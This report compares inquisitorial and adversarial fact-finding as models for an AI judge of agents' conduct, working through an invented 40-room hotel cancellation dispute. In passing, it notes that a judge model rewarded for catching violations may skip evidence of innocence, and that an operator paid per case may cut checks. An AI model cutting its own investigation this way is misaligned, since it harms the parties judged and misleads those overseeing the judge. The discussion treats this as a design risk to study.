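# Should an AI judge of agents' conduct investigate for itself or rely on what the parties submit?

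## What are the two procedures, and what does an AI judge of agents have to decide?

Courts establish facts in two main ways, through inquisitorial procedure or adversarial procedure. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge directs the search for evidence. In adversarial procedure, the disputing sides find and present the evidence, and the judge or jury chooses between their cases. According to Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025), France, Italy and much of Latin America and Africa belong to the inquisitorial tradition, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India belong to the adversarial one, though most countries mix the two in practice.

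The same choice now arises outside courts. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have started to decide whether other AI systems broke a rule, a contract or an instruction. Such a model can search the logs and databases itself or rely on what the two sides submit. The *adjudicator* is whoever decides, human or model. A *party* is a person, firm or AI system with a stake in the verdict.

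Lawyers in each tradition have long complained about the other. *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States* (Kötz, 2003) quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who thought that a judge who takes over the questioning "drops the mantle of the judge, and assumes the robe of an advocate". A judge who investigates may start to favour a side, and the outcome then depends on that one person's competence and fairness. Lawyers in the investigative tradition complain that a contest between the parties rewards winning over truth, and that the side with more money tends to win.

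### Who holds which power

"The judge directs the search" is too coarse a description to design anything with. Finding facts involves at least four separate powers, and a legal system can give each of them to a different person:

- naming the disputed facts, which fixes what the evidence has to be about
- searching for evidence
- questioning witnesses
- deciding when there is enough evidence to stop

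Here is who holds them in a French criminal investigation, a German civil case and a US civil case.

| Power | French criminal investigation | German civil case | US civil case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the disputed facts | Usually the prosecutor, in a written request | The parties, with prompting from the judge | The parties |
| Searching for evidence | The investigating judge, often through the police | Mostly the parties; the judge can order some items | The parties' lawyers |
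| Questioning witnesses | The investigating judge | The judge first, then the lawyers | The lawyers; the judge may add questions |
| Deciding when there is enough | The investigating judge | The judge | Mostly the lawyers |

The French investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) is the closest of the three to a pure inquisitor, but does not choose the case. According to Service-Public's *Judicial information (preparatory investigation)*, a French government guide, the prosecutor opens the inquiry with a document that lists the offences to investigate and identifies possible suspects. A victim can also start an inquiry under certain conditions. Article 80 of the code of criminal procedure, which French Business Law reproduces, requires a judge who comes across another possible offence to pass those facts to the prosecutor at once. The judge may then pursue the new offence if the prosecutor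 asks, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *My rights during the investigation of a crime*.

Within those limits, the judge can search homes, seize phones, order wiretaps and DNA analysis, question witnesses, bring a witness and a suspect face to face, and stage a reconstruction of the events. Police officers do some of this work on the judge's written instructions. The law requires the judge to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The accused and the victim can ask for a particular step, such as an expert report. A judge who refuses must give reasons, and they can appeal. The judge also decides when the inquiry is complete. The law sets an expected length of a year or eighteen months, depending on the offence, after which the accused or the victim can ask the judge to close the file. The judge can refuse this request too, but must give reasons.

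The investigating judge cannot convict anyone. When the investigation ends, the judge either drops the case or sends it to a separate court for trial. FACILEX's *National Report France* describes that trial as oral, public and adversarial, and the stage before it as written, secret and largely not adversarial. The opening article of the French code, in the translation on Legislationline, requires criminal procedure as a whole to be "fair and adversarial" and separates the authorities who prosecute from those who judge. An investigating judge is compulsory only for the most serious class of offence, and police and prosecutors handle most of the rest. So "inquisitorial" describes one stage of a minority of French criminal cases.

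A German civil case looks inquisitorial to an American visitor because the judge asks the questions. According to Kötz, the witness first tells the story with little interruption, the judge then tests and clarifies it, and the lawyers add a few questions at the end. The judge dictates a summary during the testimony, and nobody keeps a full transcript. The court also picks the expert witnesses.

The facts, however, come from the parties. Each side alleges what it thinks happened and names witnesses for particular allegations, and the judge cannot call a witness whom neither side named. The judge has to accept an allegation that the other side does not contest, even if the judge privately thinks it false. German lawyers call the result "formal truth", as opposed to the "material truth" that a criminal court looks for. A criminal judge may set aside a confession and seek other evidence.

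The judge's main power is to choose which of the offered evidence to hear, and in what order. Kötz gives the example of a seller who sues for the price of some goods. The buyer replies that there was no contract, that the goods were defective and that the seller sued too late. The judge may start by hearing evidence only on the defence that looks most likely to end the case, and turn to the others later if necessary.

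Scholars dispute how much of this counts as investigating. John Langbein, whose 1985 article *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* set off a long argument among American lawyers, held that German judges gather the facts and that this makes the system better. Kötz replies that the parties gather the facts and the judge tests them. He concludes that German civil procedure is adversarial too, and that calling it inquisitorial is "downright wrong".

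Kötz seems mostly right, but he overstates the point a little when he writes that the judge has no power to bring in independent evidence. The extracts from the German code in *Legal Evidence in Germany* include several such powers. Under section 144, the court may order an inspection or an expert report, and may order a party or an outsider to produce an object for that purpose. Under section 448, it may examine the parties without any request if the evidence so far has not settled a disputed fact. Section 139 also requires the court to ask questions and to press the parties to complete partial allegations. A German civil judge therefore has a modest power to investigate facts that the parties dispute, but almost no power to look for facts that nobody has raised.

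In a US civil case the parties control nearly everything. Under the principle that American courts call *party presentation*, the parties frame the issues and the court acts as a neutral arbiter of what they put forward. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced this principle in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025). An appeals court had radically reworked Sweeney's simple complaint about the quality of his lawyer, and the justices sent the case back with directions to address the claim he had actually made. In *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (2026) the Court went further and treated the principle as what separates an adversarial system from an inquisitorial one.

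American lawyers gather evidence before trial, during discovery, when each side can demand documents and answers from the opponent and from outsiders. Kötz traces this largely to the jury. A court cannot send jurors home and call them back every few weeks, so the trial has to run without long breaks, and the lawyers must collect everything beforehand because they can't pause to look for missing evidence. The judge has hardly been involved by then, so the lawyers have little idea what the judge will find important, and they search too widely. At trial they question and cross-examine the witnesses and bring experts they have chosen. Kötz has worked as an expert both for a German court and for a party in London, and he recalls how hard it was in London not to side with the client.

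Even here the judge is not entirely passive. Under *Rule 614. Court's Calling or Examining a Witness*, part of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the court may call its own witnesses and question anyone's, though the parties can object and cross-examine. Before a federal sentencing, an official collects information about the case and reports it to the judge, a practice that Duke University counts as an inquisitorial feature of American criminal law.

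Someone designing an AI judge can give it some of these powers without the others. It could question witnesses it did not choose, as a German judge does, or investigate freely within a charge that somebody else wrote, as in France.

### Agents and the records they leave

An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools on someone's behalf, such as by sending messages, changing files or making payments. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe systems that take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out, entering into transactions along the way. An early example is OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. Hadfield and Koh also discuss agents that shop for people and bargain on their behalf, possibly with other agents.

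They also point out that disputes are likely because nobody can write an instruction that covers every situation, just as nobody can write such a contract. The agent has to fill the gaps, and its choices may not match what its owner wanted. Developers cannot simply look inside the model to find out what it was aiming at, so an adjudicator has to work mainly from the agent's actions and the traces they left.

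A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of an agent's run, with its messages, its tool calls and their results. The *tool trace* is the part of the trajectory that lists the tool calls and what they returned. The *environment state* is the files, databases, accounts and settings as they stand after the agent acted. An *account* is what a party or the accused agent says happened.

An account can appear inside a trajectory, where it is easy to mistake for a recording. A logged call to a booking system is a recording. If the agent writes "I checked the terms before cancelling" in the same log, that message is an account, and it may not match the calls around it.

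The tool trace also has limits. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trajectory can look complete as text and still disagree with the environment state. The log may not include the contents of files, database records and live web pages. For example, a booking tool might return "cancelled" while the hotel's database still lists the room as taken.

### An invented dispute over 40 hotel rooms

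In an invented case, a travel firm's agent books 40 rooms at a hotel and later cancels them all. The hotel's agent claims a cancellation fee of 6,000 dollars, or 150 dollars a room. The travel firm refuses to pay, saying that the hotel's agent had confirmed free cancellation. The two companies ask a language model to decide the dispute.

Five pieces of evidence bear on the case.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it |
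|---|---|---|
| Message thread between the two agents | Whether the hotel's agent confirmed free cancellation, when, and for which rooms | Both companies, each with its own copy |
| Log of the travel firm's agent | What the firm told its agent to do, and what the agent read before it cancelled | The travel firm |
| Log of the hotel's agent | What terms the hotel let its agent offer, and what the agent looked up before it replied | The hotel |
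| Booking database | The cancellation terms on each reservation, and any later changes to them | The hotel |
| Payment record | Whether a deposit or a fee changed hands, and on what date | The payment company; each side sees its own transactions |

The companies share only the message thread. The hotel alone has two of the other items, including the database, which is probably the best single source on what the terms were.

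The model has to answer three different questions about this case, and more evidence does not help equally with all of them.

The judge has to decide what happened. Did the hotel's agent write that cancellation was free? Did the message cover all 40 rooms or only some? Did it arrive before the travel firm's agent cancelled? These are questions of fact, and each can probably be answered from a record somewhere. The difficulty is getting that record and knowing that nobody has altered it.

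The judge has to decide whether each agent was authorised to do what it did. The travel firm may never have told its agent to cancel, and the hotel may never have allowed its agent to waive a fee. The natural place to check is the instructions each company gave its agent, but they may well not cover the point. If the travel firm wrote "keep the cost of this trip down", the judge would have to interpret whether that includes cancelling 40 rooms, because no log entry will settle it.

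The adjudicator has to decide whether the conduct broke the rule. Suppose the contract sets a fee for late cancellation unless the hotel agrees otherwise in writing. The adjudicator then has to decide whether a chat message from an AI agent counts as the hotel's written agreement. The facts may be perfectly clear and the answer still open, in which case a model would learn nothing useful by checking the database again.

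The answers can also differ. The travel firm's agent might have cancelled without the firm's permission, which is a problem between the firm and its agent, while the hotel still has no right to the fee because its own agent waived it. If a model returns only a word such as "violation", nobody can tell which issue the word refers to.

Sometimes the evidence does not settle the case, and the judge can say so, which is called an *abstention*. If the two copies of the thread differ and nobody produces the database, abstaining may be the only defensible choice.

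### Two kinds of model judge

A *file-reading model* decides only from the material that someone handed it. You and colleagues express this as a single function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is what is being judged, such as a trajectory, and *C* is its context, which might include the rule, some reference documents or parts of a log. The model *J* turns the two into a verdict, *ŷ*. It has to treat *x* and *C* as all the evidence there is. In the hotel case, *x* would be the cancellation and the claim for the fee, and *C* would be the contract plus whatever each company chose to submit. If neither company submits the database entry, the model decides without it.

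An *investigating model* can fetch evidence with tools before it decides. You and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The state *s<sub>t</sub>* holds the case together with everything the model has found so far, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is the case as it arrived. At each step a policy, *π*, looks at the state and chooses a check, *a<sub>t</sub>*:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The policy may involve some chance, hence the "∼". The check then returns a result, *o<sub>t</sub>*, from whatever the model has queried:

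$$o_t = \Omega(a_t)$$

An update rule, *u*, adds the check and its result to the state, and the loop starts again from there:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

After *T* steps the function *g* turns the final state into a verdict:

$$\hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

In the hotel case, the model might start with the claim, the contract and the travel firm's copy of the thread, which contains the message "free cancellation confirmed". It first queries the booking database for the 40 reservations. Suppose that 25 of them carry free cancellation and 15 do not. The model adds this to its state and now has to determine whether the message referred to all 40 reservations or only to those 25. So it reads the log of the hotel's agent to find out which reservations the agent looked up just before it sent the message. If the log lists all 40, the travel firm's case gets stronger. The model might then stop, or it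 might check whether the hotel had let its agent waive fees at all.

The loop does not have to be this flexible. A developer can fix the list of checks in advance, let the model draw up a plan once it has read the case, or let it change course as results come in. The number of steps can also be fixed or left to the model. The category You et al. call Agent-as-a-Judge is wider than investigation, since it also includes panels of models that reassess one another's reasoning over the same file. Those panels may be useful, but they bring in no new evidence, so they are still file-reading models. A model that checks more does not always judge better, and the gains were uneven in the survey's comparison of published and reproduced scores.

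The four powers from the courtroom correspond fairly closely to parts of this loop. The policy *π* covers the search and the questioning, and whoever controls *T* decides when there is enough evidence. *s*<sub>0</sub> mostly sets which facts are in dispute before the model does anything, and someone else usually writes that part, much as the French prosecutor writes the request. *Ω* depends on the outside world, so if the hotel refuses access to its database, the model can choose the right query and still get nothing back.

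The comparison with France does not hold for the last function, *g*. A French investigating judge hands the file to another court for the verdict, whereas a model that runs the whole loop both investigates and decides the case. A file-reading model, by contrast, has none of the four powers. It cannot even question a witness, which an American trial judge may do under Rule 614.

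## What do economic models and experiments with people say about the two procedures?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a sceptical judge can sometimes learn everything from parties who would rather hide it, even if the judge sees only what they submit.

### A sceptical judge and a silent party

Suppose the only open question in the hotel dispute is how many of the 40 reservations carried a cancellation fee. The hotel knows the number because it has the database. It can produce the database or withhold it, but it cannot alter the entries. The judge knows only that every number from 0 to 40 is equally likely and that each room is worth 150 dollars.

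The judge should award nothing to a hotel that keeps quiet. If a naive judge awarded a silent hotel the average, which is 20 rooms or 3,000 dollars, a hotel with more than 20 fee-bearing rooms would do better by producing the database. A silent hotel must therefore have 20 or fewer, with an average of 10, so the judge should award only 1,500 dollars. A hotel with 11 to 20 such rooms would then also do better by producing the database, so the award for silence falls to 750 dollars. The same reasoning repeats until the award reaches zero. A hotel with 15 fee-bearing rooms therefore produces the database and collects 2,250 dollars, the correct amount.

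The judge didn't have to search for anything here, but did need to know that the database existed, which decision the hotel wanted, and that nobody could falsify the records. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can replace some of this knowledge. If the travel firm has the same records and wants the opposite decision, it will produce whatever the hotel leaves out, and even a credulous judge may get the answer right. But competition is enough only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

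The result is also fragile because, as Vaccari (2023) points out, it depends on well-informed parties who would find it prohibitively difficult to misreport. If they can misreport without too much difficulty, the judge may hear two conflicting stories and choose wrongly.

Emons and Fluet (2016) add a cost of reporting evidence and find that competing parties typically never reveal everything. In the hotel example, suppose producing the database costs 600 dollars. A hotel with 8 fee-bearing rooms that produced it would win 1,200 dollars and keep 600. If no hotel with 8 or fewer such rooms produces it, the judge awards each of them 600 dollars, the amount for the average of 4 rooms, so none of them would gain by producing it. A hotel with one fee-bearing room then collects 600 dollars instead of 150, and a hotel with 8 collects half of the correct amount. Emons and Fluet find that a more active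 judge can sometimes improve the outcome, for example by barring one party from reporting.

This argument works with a language model as judge only if the model counts silence against a party that could have spoken. Somebody also has to tell a file-reading model which records each company keeps. The assumption about forgery is doubtful for an agent's written account, which takes almost no effort to make up, but safer for a record held by an outsider, such as the payment company.

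Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, drops the assumption that the parties are honest and bases the penalty on evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how someone behaved. For example, a travel firm that received a waiver from a hotel can simply forward the hotel's message, while a firm that never received one would have to forge a thread that could be checked against the hotel's own copy.

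### Who should lose when nobody proves anything?

A party's silence is harder to interpret if the party may not have the evidence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares a procedure in which two parties argue before an arbiter with one in which the arbiter investigates alone. In the model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbiter is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

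An example with invented numbers shows where such an advantage can come from. There is a 50% chance that the hotel waived the fee. The hotel keeps good records and has decisive proof 90% of the time, whether or not it waived the fee. The travel firm has such proof 30% of the time. Each side shows its proof only if the proof helps its own case.

Now suppose that nobody shows anything. If there had been no waiver, the hotel would very probably have proved it. The probability that there was a waiver is therefore

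$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.1} = 87.5\%$$

and the judge should rule for the travel firm. This judge makes a mistake only when there was no waiver and the hotel happened to lack proof, which is 5% of all cases. Compare an arbiter who investigates alone and finds decisive proof 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' figures. That arbiter has to guess in the other 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, an error rate of 20%.

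If both parties had proof 60% of the time, silence would not favour either side, and the two procedures would do equally well in this example. The judge gains by knowing which party was more likely to have had proof.

A developer could give an AI judge that knowledge as a rule that the company running a database loses if the database is missing. But an investigating model could apply the same rule whenever a party refuses a query. Shin's investigating arbiter decides from its own investigations, whereas an AI judge could use both methods. The assumption of equal information may also fail, because a model would have more information than either company if it had access to both companies' logs, and less if both companies locked it out.

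### One investigator or two advocates

Searching for evidence takes effort, so whoever does it needs an incentive. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that this incentive is strong for two advocates, one for each side, but weak for a single investigator paid to search for both.

In a simplified version of the argument, a decision-maker can rule for one side, rule for the other, or leave things as they are. Searching for one side's evidence costs *K* and succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the search for the other side's. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins. If it turns up for both or neither, things stay as they are. The decision-maker cannot see how hard anyone searched, so pay can depend only on the ruling.

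Suppose a single investigator gets a bonus *w* whenever the ruling changes something. Searching for both sides' evidence earns the investigator 2*q*(1 − *q*)*w* − 2*K* on average. Searching for only one side's earns *qw* − *K*. The investigator will do the whole job only if

$$q(1-2q)\,w \ge K$$

An advocate who gets a bonus only when their own side wins will search if

$$q(1-q)\,w \ge K$$

which is easier to satisfy. Let a search cost 100 dollars and succeed 40% of the time. The single investigator needs a bonus of 1,250 dollars and collects it in 48% of cases, so the average bill is 600 dollars. Each advocate needs a bonus of about 417 dollars and collects it in 24% of cases. The two together cost 200 dollars, which is just the cost of the searching. If a search succeeds half the time or more, no bonus will persuade the single investigator to do both.

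An investigator who has found the message confirming free cancellation has already earned the bonus. Searching further can't increase it, and finding a later message that withdrew the offer would forfeit it, because the second discovery cancels the first. An advocate for the hotel has good reason to look for that later message.

*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for the evidence itself, a possible fix for this problem. It finds that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side.

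These findings may not fully carry over to a language model. They assume that the searcher bears the cost of searching, but a model doesn't keep the money saved by stopping early. They also assume that the searcher's effort is hidden, but a model's tool trace lists every query it made. There is evidence that models search less once they are given an account of events, but those models aren't paid by the verdict, so pay doesn't explain the effect.

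The argument could still apply in two less obvious ways. A developer who rewards a model during training for catching violations gives it the same bad incentive, because evidence of innocence could lose it a reward it has nearly earned. And a company that runs an AI judge for a flat fee per case saves money by leaving out checks. An outsider who read the tool trace could detect both problems.

### Exaggeration at a price

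The parties so far have mostly hidden evidence. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let them distort it, at a cost. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the true damages, *x*. The judge knows only how such damages are usually distributed, symmetrically around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*². A party that testifies makes a claim *x<sub>i</sub>* and pays

$$\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_i - x)^2$$

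The first term is the fixed cost of testifying. The second grows faster and faster as the claim moves away from the truth, as an expert witness might charge more for a bigger distortion. The judge wants to keep both these costs and the loss from a wrong award *x̂* low. That loss is *θ*(*x̂* − *x*)², where *θ* measures how much accuracy matters.

When the parties can choose whether to testify, they never both do. If the true damages *x* are within *γ* of the mean *μ*, neither party has enough to gain, so nobody testifies and the judge awards *μ*. If *x* is further from the mean, the party whom the truth favours testifies and exaggerates, by an amount that rises towards one unit as the distance grows. The judge expects this, corrects for it and awards exactly *x*, but the money spent on exaggerating is wasted.

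Emons and Fluet's inquisitorial judge does not search either. This judge decides whether to hear nobody, one party or both, and a party must testify if called. That is closer to a German civil judge choosing among the offered witnesses than to a French investigating judge. The expected costs are:

| Whom the judge hears | How far each party exaggerates | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No testimony | *θσ*² |
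| One party | 1 unit | *γ* + 0.5 |
| Both parties | 0.5 units | 2*γ* + 0.25 |

Two parties exaggerate less than one would because the judge averages their claims. Averaging halves the effect of a lie on the award, so a big lie isn't worth telling.

The inquisitorial judge does better when accuracy matters very little or very much. When it matters very little, the judge saves everyone money by refusing to hear the parties, and when it matters very much, the judge summons one or both and eliminates the errors. In between, it can be better to let the parties choose whether to come forward, since they do so when the judge's first guess is far off.

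For instance, with a normal distribution of variance 1, *θ* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0.5, hearing nobody costs 1.5, hearing one party costs 1, and hearing both costs 1.25. Letting the parties decide whether to testify costs only about 0.5. In nearly 40% of cases nobody testifies, and in those cases the judge's guess is close to the truth anyway.

Emons and Fluet add that a judge who could summon the parties, refuse to hear them or leave the choice to them would combine the advantages of both procedures. It seems easy to give an AI judge these options. Filing a statement costs an agent almost nothing, so *γ* is probably small. When *γ* is below 0.25, hearing both sides costs less than hearing one.

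The harder condition to meet is that lying must become steadily more difficult as the lie grows, at a rate the judge knows. If an agent can claim 6,000 dollars as easily as 600, the judge cannot work back from the claim to the truth. Both parties must also know the truth. In the hotel case, it is plausible that both know what is in the message thread, but much less plausible that both know what is in the other side's internal log.

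### When one side has more money

Emons and Fluet give both parties the same costs. Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025) let the costs differ in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*. In their model, each party slants the information it gives the court, and an inquisitorial judge has more power to limit the slant. The adversarial system produces better settlements between equals, but the inquisitorial system does better once inequality exceeds a fairly moderate level, because the judge can restrain the side with lower costs or more resources, which reduces the net bias left in the settlement.

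Parties can slant the evidence by selection alone, without lying. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model an adversarial court that decides from each side's most favourable piece of evidence, and an idealised inquisitor who averages a neutral sample.

Suppose that the hotel and the travel firm ask experts what a cancelled room cost the hotel, and that honest estimates spread evenly between 0 and 300 dollars. If each company asks three experts and submits only the estimate that most helps its case, the hotel will submit 225 dollars on average and the travel firm 75. The midpoint is 150, which is also the average honest estimate. If the hotel can afford nine experts and the travel firm only one, they will submit 270 and 150 on average, and the midpoint rises to 210. An inquisitor who averaged a neutral sample of estimates would get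 150 on average in both cases.

Kobayashi and Froeb still find that neither system is always better, since the parties start with better information than the inquisitor. A judge could also correct the midpoint after learning how many experts each side had asked, but the richer side has little reason to disclose its number.

Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find a similar trade-off in spending. The adversarial procedure costs society less for any given level of justice, but each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, which can lead to the wrong level of justice and to large inequalities. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the state controls the whole investigative budget.

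Parties to disputes between agents seem unlikely to have equal resources. A hotel chain might run hundreds of agents through its records to prepare one filing, while a traveller has a single cheap assistant. An operator could give both sides the same page limit, but that would not limit how much each side searches before it files, and in the example above each company submits just one estimate. An investigating model can make up for the difference only if it has a reasonable budget and access to the richer side's records.

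### Do partisans really search harder?

If the incentive argument is right, advocates should search harder than neutral investigators. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* with 104 first-year law students. The case was a tavern fight in which one man stabbed another with a piece of glass and pleaded self-defence. The students acted as attorneys and had five chances to buy facts with points that they believed would affect their earnings. Each extra fact took more points than the one before.

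The researchers told half the students to serve a client and paid them partly for winning. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student also learned which role the opposing attorney supposedly had. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable. Students whose opponent had the same role as they did bought the following numbers of facts on average.

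| Share of favourable facts | Partisan against partisan | Neutral with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Across both kinds of opponent, partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students when the evidence was running against them (*p* < 0.033), but not at 50% or 75%. In a lopsided case, the weaker partisan bought extra facts but the stronger one bought few. The averages add up to nearly the same total, 44.5 facts for two partisans and 42.5 for two neutral students. The number of distinct facts that reached the judge did not differ significantly.

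The mix of facts presented depended on whether the attorneys were neutral or partisan. Neutral pairs presented almost exactly the balance they had found. When the facts split 25–75, partisan pairs presented about 36–64, because the weaker side had found more facts in its favour and left out nearly all the unfavourable ones. With one partisan and one neutral attorney, the mix always shifted towards the partisan's client, for example from 50–50 to 60–40.

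Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in helping the underdog. If the first facts found are unrepresentative, a partisan attorney desperate for better evidence may correct the picture, while neutral attorneys will pass the error on. If the first facts are representative, however, the partisan attorney makes a weak case look stronger than it is.

These results fit Dewatripont and Tirole's argument only in part. The neutral students could not earn a bonus and gave up points for every fact they bought, but they still bought about 20 each. Apparently, asking them to help the judge was enough. That might be encouraging for models that investigate, since developers train them to follow instructions, but a model's willingness to keep looking has to be measured separately.

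In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's collected studies, Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like the students. A student had only one case, whereas an overworked public defender may settle a weak case and spend the time on a more promising one. An agent that represents one client in one dispute is perhaps closer to the student. If its owner gives it a fixed budget for a hundred disputes, it is in the public defender's position.

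Partisan searching can also bias testimony, which the experiment could not detect because its facts were fixed sentences. In the two studies reported in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, witnesses whom an adversary lawyer had interviewed slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant affected people who judged the case without knowing about the interview. The slant depended on the lawyer, and less manipulative lawyers frequently got testimony that hurt their own clients.

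The advocates may change as well. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing a partisan role skews how lawyers interpret the evidence and what they believe about the case. Leading questions from one side could also distort an accused agent's account, though not a log, because language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, a habit known as *sycophancy*.

### Do two speakers protect a biased judge?

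The best-known evidence for adversarial procedure is an earlier experiment by the same group, which Thibaut, Walker and Lind published in 1972. College students judged a case that again involved a fight and a claim of self-defence. The researchers first biased half of the students by reading them similar cases, in most of which the accused had acted unlawfully. All the students then heard 50 short factual statements, 25 for the defence and 25 against. In the adversarial version, one person read the prosecution's statements and another read the defence's. In the inquisitorial version, one person read all 50.

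Hearing a single speaker made no significant difference to unbiased students, but it made biased students significantly more likely to find the accused guilty. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners may discount what an open partisan tells them and be less critical of somebody who seems neutral. They also report that the side that spoke last had more influence.

In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska accepts the experiment's numbers but rejects the conclusion drawn from them. He points out that an inquisitorial judge is supposed to ask questions, but the judges in both versions only listened. They also heard finished facts, which they apparently had to take as true, so the procedure was more like closing arguments than like hearing evidence. The case also had no established right answer, so the biased students who convicted may have been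 correct and the others wrong.

This criticism seems decisive on the question of who should investigate, because both versions of the experiment tested what this report calls a file-reading judge and varied only who read out the file. The experiment is still relevant to a file-reading model, which might trust a neutral-sounding summary too readily, but only if models discount what partisan speakers say, as people apparently do. Experiments that use models as advocates can test this directly.

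Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged event, show the film to witnesses, and list everything visible in it. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, while others would listen as lawyers examined and cross-examined them. The researchers could then compare each judge's findings with the list. Such a test would be easier to run with agents, because an experimenter can plant a violation in a simulated company and keep a complete record of it.

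He did not think the investigating judge would necessarily do better. An investigating judge must know something about the case to ask useful questions, so the judge forms an early theory and may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. A passive judge can suspend judgment for longer. An investigating model has a similar problem to the extent that its first reading of the claim determines which log it opens first.

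Diamond and Zeisel objected more generally that the experiments contrasted two extremes, while real courts mix the two procedures and the best arrangement might lie somewhere in between. They also doubted that students could stand in for the general public.

### Who holds the hidden fact?

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues came closer to comparing the two procedures in an experiment published in 2000. In the adversarial version, the judge, called a referee, stayed passive until the decision, and two opposing parties controlled what information came out. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. One party deserved to lose and held hidden information that would discredit his case.

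The inquisitorial version brought out more of the truth and led to more accurate decisions when the party who deserved to win knew nothing of the opponent's secret. If that party had a clue about what the opponent was hiding, the adversarial version did better on both measures.

In the hotel case, suppose the booking database contains a note that reads "fee waived for this group". If the travel firm does not know about the note, it cannot demand it, and the hotel will not mention it. A judge who searches the database might find it. But if the hotel's agent once let slip that "the group terms changed on Tuesday", the travel firm knows exactly what to ask about, while an outside judge may well miss the significance of the remark.

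*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) also tested Shin's prediction that adversarial judges learn more from an inconclusive contest, using the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Contrary to the prediction, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases. Adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed stake equally.

Shin's argument requires a judge who works out which party should have had the proof and rules against that party if it stays silent. These human referees seem to have compromised between the two sides instead. A language model could do the calculation if someone gave it the probabilities, but in most disputes nobody knows them. The designer of an AI judge can at least ask whether the injured party would recognise that a record was missing and know to demand it. A company that kept its own copy of a message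 thread probably would, but a customer whose agent dealt with a closed booking system may not know that a note existed.

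## How does a model investigate a case for itself?

An investigating model could find a fee waiver the customer never knew about, but only if it searches for one. Before its first query, it has to turn the allegation into conditions it can check.

### From an allegation to a list of checks

The claim that the travel firm owes 6,000 dollars is too broad to check directly. If the contract sets a fee for late cancellation unless the hotel agrees otherwise in writing, the model can split the claim into three conditions for each room:

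- the travel firm's agent cancelled after the deadline
- the reservation carried a fee
- the hotel had not agreed in writing to free cancellation

In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) built a judge that first proposes the conditions under which an agent would have caused harm, then checks them with read-only tools, which can inspect the environment but not change it. If the judge never sees the relevant evidence, the researchers count its answer as an abstention rather than a finding that nothing was wrong.

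The judge's tools should be read-only because a judge that changes the records damages its own evidence. That is hard to guarantee when the judge has to operate software through a screen. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check whether agents had finished tasks in ordinary software. Inspecting a program can alter what the agent left behind, which was one reason they allowed only one inspection of each finished run during training.

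The judge in VeriCUA marks every check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A separate model then inspects only the unresolved ones and reports back, and the judge updates its list.

In the hotel dispute, suppose the travel firm's agent cancelled after the deadline and both companies accept the message "free cancellation confirmed" as genuine. Either the message covered all 40 rooms and the firm owes nothing, or it covered only some and the firm owes the fee on the rest. A model might investigate which is true as follows.

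| Check | Result | Effect on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Current terms in the booking database | 25 rooms have free cancellation and 15 carry a fee | Favours "only some rooms", so the firm would owe 2,250 dollars |
| Log of the hotel's agent just before the message | The agent opened the whole group booking | Slightly favours "all 40 rooms" |
| Change history of the 15 reservations | All 15 had free cancellation that day, and the hotel added the fee the next day | Strongly favours "all 40 rooms" |
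| Later messages between the agents | Nobody told the travel firm about the new fee | Rules out a later agreement in the thread |

A model that stopped after the first check would have awarded the hotel 2,250 dollars. It can reasonably stop after the fourth, because the payment record is unlikely to change the answer and the remaining question, whether a chat message counts as written agreement, is about the contract.

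The model should log each query with its source and result. Otherwise neither company can tell whether the model based its verdict on the database or on something the hotel's agent wrote about it.

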